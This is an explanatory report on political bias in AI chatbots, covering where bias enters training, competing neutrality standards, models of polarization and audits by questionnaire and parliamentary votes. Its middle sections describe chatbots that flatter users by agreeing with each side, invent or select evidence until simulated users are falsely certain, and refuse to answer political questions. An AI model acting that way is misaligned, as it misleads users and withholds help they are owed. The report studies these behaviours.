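# Political Bias in Generative AI: Audits, Transparency Reports and the Risk of Social Division

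## What political bias in a chatbot is and how it is studied

A chatbot is politically biased when its answers systematically favor one party, ideology or side of a dispute, through what they say, what they leave out or which requests the chatbot declines. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and similar chatbots run on large language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) reports that 13 percent of eligible UK voters used such a chatbot for election information in the week before the country's 2024 election.

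The word "systematic" matters because a model picks among likely continuations partly at random, so one lopsided answer may be chance. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a model with no lean on average can produce slanted individual answers. There is no agreement beyond this point. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, wrote in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that the field has no agreed definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it.

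### Where bias can enter

Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. During this phase, called pre-training, the model learns which words tend to follow which, so it becomes likely to produce opinions that are common in the text. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, found early language models in all four quadrants of the political compass, a questionnaire with an economic and a social axis. They suspected that the training text explained the differences, because older models had learned largely from books and newer ones from web pages, which tend to be more liberal.

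In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from six datasets used to train three openly documented models, and used two other language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5 percent of the pre-training documents leaned either way. Among those, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one. This method missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the real gap may be wider.

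The same team then compared the documents' positions on eight policy issues with the models' positions. The two matched closely, with an average correlation of 0.88, and in most models the match was present before any further training. But eight issues is a small sample for a correlation, and nobody retrained a model on altered text to see whether its answers would change.

In post-training, the next stage, developers show the model example conversations and adjust it toward answers that people, or other models, prefer. Ceron and colleagues found less political material in the two post-training datasets they examined, but a stronger left-leaning tilt, with roughly 4.5 and 6.3 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. Another source of bias is the reward model, a second model that scores candidate answers so that training can make high-scoring kinds more common. *On the Relationship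 between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) reports tests in which several open-source reward models gave left-leaning political statements higher average scores than their right-leaning counterparts.

Companies also steer post-training deliberately. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes a Model Spec, which it describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for model behavior. Anthropic uses a comparable document, *Claude's constitution*, in training. Since early 2024, Anthropic has also rewarded Claude for answers that match written character traits, one of which is that nobody should be able to identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Models don't always follow these documents. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts that an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, so that it bent its answers toward what users seemed to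 want to hear, although the Model Spec prohibited this.

The remaining influences act after training. A system prompt contains standing instructions that the model reads before the user's first message, and a company can rewrite it quickly. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Andrew Hall teaches, he and two coauthors found that users saw a left slant in popular models and that a small change to the prompt moved many of the models toward more neutral, more trusted answers. Metaxa and Engler write that companies are inconsistent about disclosing such changes.

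If the chatbot searches the web, its answer also depends on which pages the search returns. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's report on its own bias test, excludes web search because separate systems retrieve and select the sources. A good score on that test therefore doesn't cover answers that draw on web search.

The newest complication is memory, which ChatGPT gained in 2024 and most competitors later added. A chatbot with memory can store a user's name, job, location, preferences and earlier conversations, so two people who type the same question may send the model different input. When a model adapts its answers to this information, researchers call it personalization. A model's default answer is the one it gives without any information about the user.

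### Four faults that share one name

Invented answers about a proposal to raise the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour can illustrate what people mean when they call a chatbot biased.

Suppose someone with no history on the service asks a chatbot whether Congress should raise the minimum wage. The chatbot lists higher pay, less poverty and lower staff turnover, then adds that some people worry about jobs. Every sentence may be accurate, but the default answer still favors the raise. OpenAI calls this asymmetric coverage, and treats it as a separate fault when a model states a political opinion as its own. Fact-checking would catch neither. Kuenzler and Schmid (2025), in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, stress that favoritism can appear in claims that are neither true nor false. They also distinguish this "communication bias" from data bias, which is skewed training text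 and a possible cause, and from automation bias, which is people's readiness to accept what a machine tells them.

Suppose two campaign volunteers ask a chatbot for persuasive essays, one for the raise and one against it. The supporter gets three developed paragraphs and the opponent gets a few bullet points. Neither volunteer can notice this unequal help, because each sees only one essay. To detect it, someone has to send both requests and compare the results.

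A chatbot that writes an essay for one side and refuses to write one for the other is plainly biased, but one that refuses both is harder to judge. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer the questions on two political quizzes. Fisher and colleagues count consistent refusal among the workable approximations of neutrality, because it treats all sides alike and is easy to understand. But it also leaves the user without an answer, which can do real harm when the question is about something like a minority group's legal rights. OpenAI scores a refusal as bias whenever the Model Spec gives no valid reason for it.

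American broadcasting went through something similar. From 1949, the Fairness Doctrine required licensed stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views, and many people believe stations responded by avoiding controversy, according to *AI’s Political Architecture*.

The last fault is political sycophancy, which has no fixed direction. If a shop owner writes that a $15 minimum wage would ruin small businesses, the chatbot agrees and makes the complaint stronger. If a cashier writes that only greedy employers oppose the raise, the chatbot agrees with that too. An auditor who averaged these opposite answers would find no lean, and one who collected only default answers would miss the problem. OpenAI measures a version of this fault as "user escalation". It also penalizes the reverse, dismissing a user's view, for example by putting the user's own phrase in scare quotes.

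### Three standards of neutrality

Anyone who calls an answer biased has some unbiased answer in mind, but that answer is hard to define. Fisher and colleagues argue that full neutrality is impossible because the midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, silence tends to help whichever side is stronger, and the ideal of neutrality already rests on particular values such as tolerance. They add that neutrality can still come in degrees, an idea they take from the philosopher Joseph Raz.

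Political neutrality in a chatbot should not be defined as never changing anybody's mind, because people should sometimes be persuaded. Stray (2025) argues in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that a developer who trained for this would get a chatbot that works to stop people from changing their minds, by hiding good evidence or even lying about it. Three other standards remain in use.

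OpenAI's standard is objectivity. The Model Spec describes the core idea as "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources" (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*). Under this standard, the slant of a question may affect the tone of the answer, but the reasoning, coverage and facts should stay the same. Someone still has to decide which viewpoints are significant and which sources are reliable, and Stray considers objectivity too incoherent a concept to be useful.

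Anthropic aims for even-handedness, which means Claude should help equally well and equally willingly with requests from opposing sides. It should be able to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognize and support. Testers can check for even-handedness by comparing two answers, without first settling who is right. But as critics of balance have long argued, equal treatment can make a fringe position look like half of a live debate.

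The third standard, maximum equal approval, comes from Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Under this standard, the public judges the answers, and the best answer to a controversial question is the one that both sides approve of equally and as highly as possible.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally, using s₁ and s₂ for the average approval that an answer gets from each side, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method first discards any answer for which there is an alternative that one side likes more and the other side likes at least as much. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier. The method then selects the one with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|.

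Four made-up answers to the minimum wage question show why both steps are necessary.

| Answer | Approval from supporters of the raise | Approval from opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for the raise | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Argues against it | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Gives both cases | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Politely refuses | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

The refusal has the smallest gap in approval between the two sides, but both sides prefer the answer that gives both cases, so the refusal is eliminated in the first step and the two-sided answer wins. Under the theory, exactly one point on the frontier has equal approval from both sides, provided that approval can vary smoothly from answer to answer and each side likes some answers more than the other side does. In practice, researchers can only pick the best of the answers they have tested.

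An obvious objection is that people may approve of false answers. Stray and colleagues limit their test to questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, and leave out questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They expect people to give lower ratings to misleading arguments from the other side, which would favor accurate answers, but they leave that for others to test. Someone also has to decide which groups count as sides. Critics of formal equality would say that giving a strong group and a weak one equal weight preserves the status quo. One reply is that equal weight already gives a small group more influence than weighting by size would.

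The same text can meet one standard and fail another, because even-handedness compares two answers, whereas maximum equal approval compares how two audiences rate one answer. If the two campaign volunteers' essays were equally good, the pair would be even-handed and would also pass OpenAI's test, which makes an exception when the user asks for one side. But neither essay alone would come close to equal approval. When Stray and colleagues had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 issues, answers written from the conservative side averaged 0.74 among people on that side and 0.48 among their opponents. Liberal answers averaged 0.75 among supporters and 0.47 among opponents.

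Giving each side equal space does not guarantee the best answer either. The team had GPT-5.4 write balanced answers that gave each side a paragraph of the same length and ended without taking a side. By the approval standard, these answers did best on 12 of the 20 issues, and a default answer from Claude, Gemini or GPT did best on the other eight. Abortion was the hardest case. People on the conservative side approved of the balanced answer 26 percent less than of one that argued their own view, which the researchers attributed to the mere presence of the opposing case. Liberals could be just as unyielding on other subjects. "There are not two sides of this coin," one participant wrote of a balanced answer on school vouchers.

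The standards would diverge further on questions of fact. If the evidence on whether a $15 minimum wage reduces employment pointed firmly one way, an objective answer would have to report it, even if one side disapproved. This conflict can arise in practice. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which optimizing models for truthfulness made them lean left.

### Audits, reports and polarization

An audit is a test that sends a system controlled questions and analyzes the answers by a fixed method. The auditor usually works from outside the company, with no access to the model's internals. A self-test is a bias test that a company designs and runs on its own models. The company knows its system far better than any outsider, but it also chooses the questions, the scoring and the rival models for comparison. A transparency report is a developer's published account of how it built, instructed and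 tested a model, including any results on bias.

Most audits test chatbots at a single point in time. Metaxa and Engler also want longitudinal monitoring, which means asking chatbots the same questions daily or weekly and keeping the answers. Their reason is that nobody can go back and put new questions to last year's chatbot.

The possible harm, polarization, can be of two kinds. Issue polarization is when groups grow further apart in their opinions on policy, for example if supporters and opponents of a $15 minimum wage moved toward more extreme positions. Affective polarization is when political groups grow to dislike and distrust each other more, whatever their members think about policy. The two can move in opposite directions. Metaxa and Engler cite an analysis of Reddit's largest political forum, which found that the release of ChatGPT increased ideological division there while toxicity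 and affective polarization fell.

This report asks whether audits and transparency reports can reliably detect political bias in chatbots, and whether that bias divides people or hardens what they already believe. These are separate questions because a chatbot could have a measurable political lean without dividing anyone. It could also pass every test of its default answers and still drive people apart by agreeing with each of them.

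## How a biased chatbot could divide people: the arguments

Political bias in chatbots could divide people or draw everyone toward the same opinions. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, describes two ways it could divide them. If most chatbots lean in one direction, as Rozado's tests suggested, the public could split into those who accept AI answers as authoritative and those who see AI as a tool of ideological control. If chatbots lean in different directions, people could each pick one that reinforces what they already believe. Rozado thinks the variety of political leanings could grow as freely available models catch up with commercial ones and become cheaper to customize.

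In *Pro-social media*, Matthews notes that the three old American television networks had little to gain from being different and settled on a similar approach, whereas a market with dozens of channels rewards a channel for standing out. The chatbot market resembles both, since a few companies run the most popular chatbots but small groups can adapt an open model to their own politics.

A single chatbot could also divide people by agreeing with each of them. Kuenzler and Schmid warn that answers tailored to users' preferences can create echo chambers, in which people mainly encounter opinions like their own.

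The opposite worry is that the range of opinion could narrow if everyone consults chatbots with the same political lean. Rozado argues that a society with fewer viewpoints would be worse at solving complicated problems.

### A simple model of the gap

A little arithmetic shows when these arguments conflict. Suppose that talking to a chatbot changes a person's opinion as follows:

new opinion = old opinion + w × (chatbot's position − old opinion)

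Here −1 is the average opinion on the left, +1 is the average on the right, and w is the chatbot's influence. Someone with w = 0 ignores the chatbot, someone with w = 1 adopts its position, and someone with a negative w moves away from it. The gap between the groups starts at 2.00. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Left afterward | Right afterward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
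| Both groups use a chatbot at −0.4, with w = 0.1 | −0.94 | 0.86 | 1.80 |
| The left uses it, the right ignores it | −0.94 | 1.00 | 1.94 |
| The left uses it, the right reacts against it (w = −0.05) | −0.94 | 1.07 | 2.01 |
| Each group uses its own chatbot, at −1.5 or +1.5 (w = 0.1) | −1.05 | 1.05 | 2.10 |
| One chatbot mirrors each user | −1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The shared chatbot clearly favors the left, yet it narrows the gap. When both groups have the same w, the new gap is (1 − w) times the old one whatever the chatbot's lean, so a chatbot at 0 or −3 would also produce 1.80. The lean does shift the average opinion, from 0 to −0.04. After ten such conversations, the gap would be 0.70 and the average −0.26. So a shared lean may be unfair to one side, and may make opinion more uniform, without polarizing anyone.

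Another mechanism, such as backlash or sorting, has to widen the gap. Backlash can do so in this example only if the right moves away by more than the 0.06 that the left moves toward the center. Sorting, where each group chooses its own chatbot, widens the gap only if the chatbots are more extreme than their users. With chatbots at −0.5 and +0.5, the gap would shrink to 1.90.

Similarly, distrust widens the gap only if the chatbot is more extreme than the users who still trust it. When the right ignores a chatbot at −0.4, the gap still narrows, because the left-wing users who trust it move toward a more moderate position. If the chatbot were at −1.5, they would move to −1.05 and the gap would grow to 2.05.

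Researchers who model the spread of opinions have had difficulty explaining polarization for decades. In the classic DeGroot model, people repeatedly average their neighbors' opinions until they all agree. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) recounts how later models produced polarization by adding forces that amplify opinions or push them apart. *Analysis and Consensus Control of Emergent Dynamic Polarization in Minimally-Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics* (2026) lists other additions, including hostile ties between people, unequal influence and confirmation bias.

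### How far a shared lean could spread

A chatbot may also affect people who don't use it, because its users influence others. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, studied language models that edit people's social media posts. Even when instructed to preserve the meaning, the models shifted the posts' opinions in consistent directions, for example toward gun control and against atheism.

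The team then modeled a social network in which AI edits people's posts. Each person combines their original opinion with the opinions that appear in their friends' edited posts. In the simplest version, the editing follows the same formula as the worked example. The AI acts as what the researchers call an "invisible neighbor", which influences everyone and never changes position.

If everybody gives 30 percent of the weight to their original opinion, friends influence each other equally, and w is 0.1, the average opinion ends up shifting 1.9 times as far as the AI's one-time push. In simulations on part of the real Twitter network, with 60 percent of users relying on AI editing, the shift was as much as 8.9 times the initial push. These results are a reason to care about a small lean, though they suggest a risk of the population drifting in one direction rather than dividing.

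Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, add a feedback loop. In their model, people estimate some unknown quantity from their own observations and from an AI adviser, while the adviser learns from what the people believe. Users mistake the adviser's answer for independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own opinions, so they count the same evidence again and again. The group becomes permanently confident in a wrong answer if

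number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

With 100 users, the condition is met if both kinds of trust exceed 0.1. This is less alarming than it looks for a chatbot with millions of users, because a chatbot that learns from more people may give each one less weight. Fact-checking and other outside information also work against lock-in.

Qiu and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 Nano simulate 100 people who consulted a shared adviser about opinions taken from Reddit. On one question, about Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's legacy, two clusters of opinion had merged into one narrow cluster after 200 rounds. Real people might be harder to sway. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* cites research in which language models told to argue a perspective drifted back toward their own biases.

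*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends the DeGroot model with an AI system that trains on people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. People still reach a consensus, but the groups that dominate the training data have too much influence on it. If the majority is overrepresented and people talk mostly within their own group, the consensus moves further from what the whole population's information would support. Giving the minority extra weight can help when the groups are moderately separate but can backfire when they are very separate.

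Acemoglu and colleagues also find that replacing several specialized systems with one global system makes people less accurate about at least one topic. This suggests a drawback to having everyone use the same chatbot. It doesn't support having separate Democratic and Republican chatbots, because the specialized systems in the study are like local newspapers, and each learns from people who know its subject. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) raises a related concern, that a few AI systems could determine which issues get attention as well as which opinions circulate.

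### When chatbots learn from their own audiences

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) present a detailed formal model of sorting in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*. They describe a "centrifugal alignment spiral" in which people choose chatbots partly by politics, companies train each chatbot on its own users' feedback, and the chatbots drift apart. The larger differences then make people sort themselves even more.

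The simulation has 5,000 users and four chatbots. Each user has a fixed political position between −1 and +1, and these positions cluster around −0.4 and +0.4. The chatbots start near 0, with small random differences. In every round, each user picks a chatbot and is more likely to pick a politically closer one. A setting called α controls how much closeness matters. At the main value, α = 4, a user choosing between two chatbots would pick the closer one about 60 percent of the time if it were closer by 0.1.

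Each chatbot then moves:

new position = old position + η × (average feedback from its users − old position) − λ × old position

The η term pulls the chatbot toward its own audience. The λ term pulls it back toward 0 and represents a company's efforts to keep its chatbot near a neutral baseline. The main simulation uses η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01 and runs for 100 rounds.

The small initial differences grew, although no company in the simulation was trying to build a partisan product. Chatbots that began slightly to the left or right usually stayed on that side, and their starting and final positions correlated at 0.97. When the researchers shuffled the feedback among chatbots, the effect almost disappeared, even though users still chose by politics. Users' political choices therefore drove the chatbots apart only when each chatbot received feedback from its own users.

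To find realistic values for η, the team trained pairs of identical open language models on simulated feedback. One copy learned from an audience that was 90 percent Democratic and the other from one that was 90 percent Republican. The copies then disagreed on 12 to 41 percent of 160 new survey questions that divide the parties, depending on the model. In all five runs for each model, the average difference was in the expected political direction. But when two of the models were trained more gently, their copies disagreed on only 3 to 4 percent of questions.

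The 90-to-10 split was a stress test, and α = 4 is near the top of the range the team inferred from an experiment on how people choose chatbots. Across the plausible values, the initial differences grew in some simulations but not in others. Nobody has yet shown the full spiral in a real market.

The model is also limited as an account of polarization because its users never change their minds, even as the chatbots move apart and their audiences do too. Under the update rule, a chatbot settles at η/(η + λ) of its audience's average position, which is five-sixths at the main settings, so it ends up more moderate than its users.

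With such chatbots at −0.83 and +0.83, the gap in the worked example is 1.97, slightly narrower than the original 2.00 but much wider than the 1.80 that a shared chatbot produces. On these assumptions, sorting removes most of a moderating influence without making the groups more extreme. The groups would become more extreme only if the chatbots were more extreme than their users, which might happen if the most partisan users supplied most of the feedback or if someone built a chatbot to promote a cause.

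Pooling feedback from all users could stop the spiral. In a small test with one training run per setting, two copies differed on 3.8 percent of questions with full pooling, down from 31.9 percent. But competing companies have little reason to share feedback. Pooling also brings back the problem that Acemoglu and colleagues identify, because someone must decide how much each group counts. Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge this and call for public oversight of that decision.

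Companies could also keep a politically mixed audience by having one chatbot answer Democrats and Republicans differently. This would weaken the pressure on users to split between chatbots by party, but the chatbot would reflect each group's views back to it, and these differences would be less visible than differences between products.

### Certainty without movement

Mirroring leaves the gap at 2.00 in the table because the formula does not include certainty. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models certainty with a user who updates beliefs correctly by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. The user states a guess, and the chatbot responds with the kind of evidence one would expect if the guess were true. The user's only mistake is to treat this as independent evidence about the world.

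Suppose a user thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a $15 minimum wage would cost jobs. The user tells a chatbot that it would with probability 0.6, and otherwise says that it would not. Suppose also that each piece of evidence the chatbot gives has a 60 percent chance of supporting the stated view. After one reply, the user's belief will be either 69 percent, with probability 0.52, or 50 percent, with probability 0.48. The average is still 60 percent. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds in general, so a population of such users gets no closer to the truth, but each person grows more confident in some answer as the conversation continues. They tested the idea by asking people to find the rule behind a number puzzle. Of those using ordinary GPT-5.1, 5.9 percent found it, compared with 29.5 percent of those who saw examples chosen without regard to their guesses.

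A chatbot can push its users' opinions apart without changing the average opinion. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who began exactly undecided about a yes-or-no fact and had 100 exchanges with a chatbot. When the chatbot always picked or invented the evidence that best supported the user's latest statement, half of the users became at least 99 percent certain of the false answer. The answer each user came to believe depended on the opinion they happened to express first. In politics, people's first statements often follow party lines, so the resulting certainty could follow them too.

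Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence made false certainty less common but did not eliminate it, because selectively presented true facts can also mislead. Warning users also helped, but only partly. Warned users were most vulnerable to moderate sycophancy, because they could recognize a chatbot that nearly always agreed with them and learn to discount what it said.

These simulations concern questions with a correct answer, and the simulated users have no other source of information. A dispute over the minimum wage, by contrast, is partly about values, and people hear about it from employers, relatives and the news. The simulations show that mirroring can divide reasonable people, but they cannot show how often it does.

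### What the arithmetic leaves out

The worked example covers only issue polarization. Someone on the right who ignores a left-leaning chatbot keeps the same policy opinions but may come to resent the people who rely on it. That resentment would be affective polarization, which the gap in the table does not measure. The gap also does not measure disputes over facts, in which two groups want similar policies but no longer accept the same sources.

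The effect also depends on which media a chatbot replaces. In a passage that the Ukrainian news site Hvylya quotes, Matthews calls chatbots an "epistemically converging" technology, meaning that they bring people's views of reality closer together after social media pulled them apart. Even a biased chatbot might reduce division if it leads people to spend less time on partisan feeds. The philosopher Dan Williams makes a similar case but concedes, Hvylya reports, that expert opinion is often wrong and that convergence could reduce the diversity of ideas.

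To test for shared pull, researchers can randomly assign people from both parties to use the same chatbot or none, then compare how far each party's views move. The same experiment would reveal backlash if one party's views moved away from the chatbot's position. Repeated surveys could show whether trust in AI is splitting along party lines.

To show sorting, researchers would have to link people's politics to the chatbots they use and determine whether those chatbots are more extreme than their users. To detect mirroring, auditors can pose as different kinds of users and ask a chatbot the same question, and experimenters can record people's opinions and how certain they are of them.

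Testing whether chatbots make opinions more uniform requires tracking the variety of opinions over time. Qiu and colleagues tried something close to this with logs of real conversations with GPT models. They found lasting drops in the variety of ideas in users' messages after new versions came out, although variety increased in some cases.

Feedback loops take many rounds to develop, so a single experiment could miss them. The independent monitoring platforms Rozado proposes would help by recording how chatbots' positions change. But the formula requires the chatbot's position as an input, which someone has to measure in practice.

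## Audits by political questionnaire

The oldest and still the most common way to measure a chatbot's political position is to give it a test written for people and score the answers. Placing models on a scale makes them easy to compare, but a model's score can change when the auditor changes the questions or the way of asking them.

### The tests and how they work

Auditors most often use the Political Compass Test, which has been online since 2001. It presents 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and offers four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website combines the answers into an economic score and a social score, each from −10 to +10. Negative scores mean left on the economic axis and libertarian on the social axis.

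The website's scoring formula is secret, but *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed it from the scores given to 372 sets of random answers. Only 18 propositions affect the economic coordinate, so each has a large effect on it. Another 43 affect the social coordinate, and one affects neither. Random answers produce economic scores with a standard deviation of about 2 points, so a single score of −2 could be due to chance.

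Auditors also use the Political Typology quiz from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, and questionnaires that match voters to parties. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) applies a German questionnaire of the second kind to language models. For each statement, a party earns two points if it takes the same position as the user, one point if exactly one of them is neutral, and none otherwise.

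Whoever designs a test with a left–right scale has to decide where the center is. Debevc and colleagues point out that there is no reason to expect the average citizen to land at the midpoint of the Political Compass. An alternative is to ask the model questions from a public opinion survey and check which respondents gave similar answers.

For that comparison, auditors often use the Wasserstein distance. It measures how much probability one would have to move, and how many steps along the ordered answers, to turn one set of answers into another. When neighboring answers are one step apart, the distance is the sum of the gaps between the running totals:

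W(P, Q) = Σ |P(answer ≤ k) − Q(answer ≤ k)|

The sum covers every answer k except the last. Here is an invented survey question about the minimum wage:

| | Raise it to $15 | Raise it by less | Leave it alone | Running totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70, 0.90 |
| Democrats | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.60, 0.85 |
| Republicans | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20, 0.50 |

The model's distance from the Democrats is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, and its distance from the Republicans is 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.90. Some auditors divide each distance by the largest possible distance, which is 2 for a question with three answers, and get 0.075 and 0.45. Either way, the model counts as closer to the Democrats on this question.

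Counting questions this way does not show how much closer a model is to one party than to the other. A model that always chose "raise it by less" would count as closer to the Republicans, although its distance would be 0.70 from them and 0.75 from the Democrats.

### What the tests have found

Early audits found that ChatGPT leaned left. In 2023, Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte gave it the Political Compass test and statements from party-matching questionnaires. As Azzopardi and Moshfeghi recount in *POW* (2025), ChatGPT scored as left-libertarian, supported flight taxes, rent controls and abortion rights, and matched the Green parties in Germany and the Netherlands. David Rozado found a left lean on 14 of 15 tests of ChatGPT in 2023, and in 23 of 24 models in 2024.

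Santurkar and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers with those of Pew survey respondents. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that the leading models answered more like educated, liberal Americans than like the general public. Companies have since replaced all of these early models, but their successors' results look similar.

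*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, January 2026) reports results for 26 models that each took three political tests ten times. On the Political Compass, 25 of the 26 scored in the left-libertarian quadrant. The exception, Cohere's Command R, was economically left but slightly authoritarian. Economic scores ranged from −6.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to −0.4 for Grok 4, all on the left.

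Each model's scores barely changed from one run to the next. Differences between models accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in economic scores and 96 percent in social scores. Randomness in the models' word choice therefore can't explain the lean, but the wording of the prompt still could, because every run used the same one.

Törnberg and Schimmel tested six models in April 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All six leaned left on the Political Compass, on 25 questions from Pew's typology quiz and on 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys. The models' average Compass answers ranged from −0.42 to −1.23 on a scale from −2 to +2.

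On the survey questions, the models were closer to Democrats 57 to 63 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no lean. On the 293 questions that divided the parties most, the figure was 75 to 82 percent. An auditor can therefore make the same lean look modest or large by choosing different questions. The human answers date from 2017 to 2021, so they may not match what each party's supporters think now.

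The Political Compass is also unbalanced. Törnberg and Schimmel count 36 propositions for which agreeing is the right-wing answer and 20 for which it is the left-wing answer. A model that tends to agree would therefore score further right, so the left-wing scores appeared despite this imbalance. But those scores came from answers to an anonymous questioner, and they shifted sharply when the questioner claimed to be a conservative Republican.

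### Votes on real motions

The author of a questionnaire chooses a few dozen statements, and that choice can favor one side. Parliamentary records contain thousands of proposals that no test author picked. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) collected 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions. They kept only the part of each motion that proposes an action, because the preamble often contains persuasive language. Then they had language models vote for or against each motion, with abstention as a third option for the Spanish motions, and compared the models' votes with the parties' votes.

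In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing parties, such as Geert Wilders's PVV in the Netherlands, the Progress Party in Norway and Vox in Spain. The pattern held when the team paraphrased the instructions in Dutch and Norwegian, although smaller models sometimes changed individual votes.

The same votes looked less left-wing in a second analysis. The researchers used regression to relate parties' votes to political scientists' ratings of those parties, then estimated ratings for the models from the models' votes. In the Netherlands, the models scored between about 4 and 6 on the economic scale, where 5 is the middle. On cultural issues, they were closer to the Christian Democrats than to the progressive parties. These estimates are rough because the regression was fitted to at most 15 parties per country.

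Chen and colleagues also tested whether a party's name affects a model's vote. Their index is the percentage of motions a model supports when the prompt attributes them to a party, minus the percentage it supports when the prompt names no party. If a model supported 60 of 100 motions when the prompt named no party, but 48 when the same motions were attributed to Vox, its index for Vox would be −12.

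Models tended to support a proposal less when it was attributed to a right-wing party, and this effect was strong for GPT-4o mini in all three countries. This is clearer evidence of unequal treatment than a model's position on a political map, because the proposal is identical each time. Increases in support for particular parties' proposals were weaker and less consistent. Llama 2, for instance, became more supportive when a proposal was attributed to almost any Spanish party.

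One weakness of the benchmark is that it tested old, mostly small models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Another is that a model that tends to vote "for" would match the parties that support the most motions, whatever their ideology.

A related test in *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) had models predict how members of the European Parliament voted. The predictions were more accurate for left-leaning and centrist groups. This could reflect a political lean, or the training text may have contained more about those groups.

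### Wording, language and answer format

The best-known criticism of these audits is that their results may depend on small differences in wording. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) wrote ten versions of the question that introduces each proposition in the Political Compass test, for example replacing "opinion" with "view". GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis with one version, and −3.2 and −4.4 with another. Shifts like this were larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the Political Compass website's 2020 chart.

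GPT-3.5 also contradicted itself across versions of the prompt on 23 of the 62 propositions. It agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Still, both models in this experiment stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten versions.

Debevc and colleagues studied such effects more systematically in eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. They varied the language, instructions, context, answer labels and option order, among other things. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they sampled 300 configurations spread across the possibilities. For each proposition, they recorded the probability that the model assigned to each of the four options, rather than a single answer.

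Reversing the options proved important. Otherwise, a model that always chose the first option, regardless of the proposition, would score more than 4 points from the center on the social axis.

The larger models leaned left and libertarian on average across the configurations. Switching among 14 languages often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. A shift of that size could reorder similar models, but it would not make Gemma 3 12B right-wing, because that model averaged −2.7 on the economic axis. Some instructions had much larger effects. When models wrote an answer before choosing an option, telling them to accept each statement's premise moved their social scores 0.6 to 3.1 points toward the authoritarian side.

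A score near zero doesn't prove that a model is neutral, either. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored close to the center because its answers had little to do with the questions. Its preferred answers to the economic propositions leaned left half the time, as expected by chance, compared with 71 percent of the time for the 27B version.

Instructing the 27B model to answer as a centrist also made it seem misleadingly moderate, because it mostly gave milder versions of the same answers. The share of economic answers that were "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" fell from 61 to 21 percent, but the share that leaned left fell only from 71 to 64 percent.

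The prompt's language can matter more in disputes between countries. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 mostly international issues, using direct questions, added arguments, reversed wording and translations. A model's stance stayed the same throughout in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. Translation changed the most stances, and models tended to support the country whose language the prompt used.

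In the same study, DeepSeek supported the Chinese government's position on all five questions about China, while the other models mostly opposed it. A left–right score could miss this kind of bias.

### Forced choices and free answers

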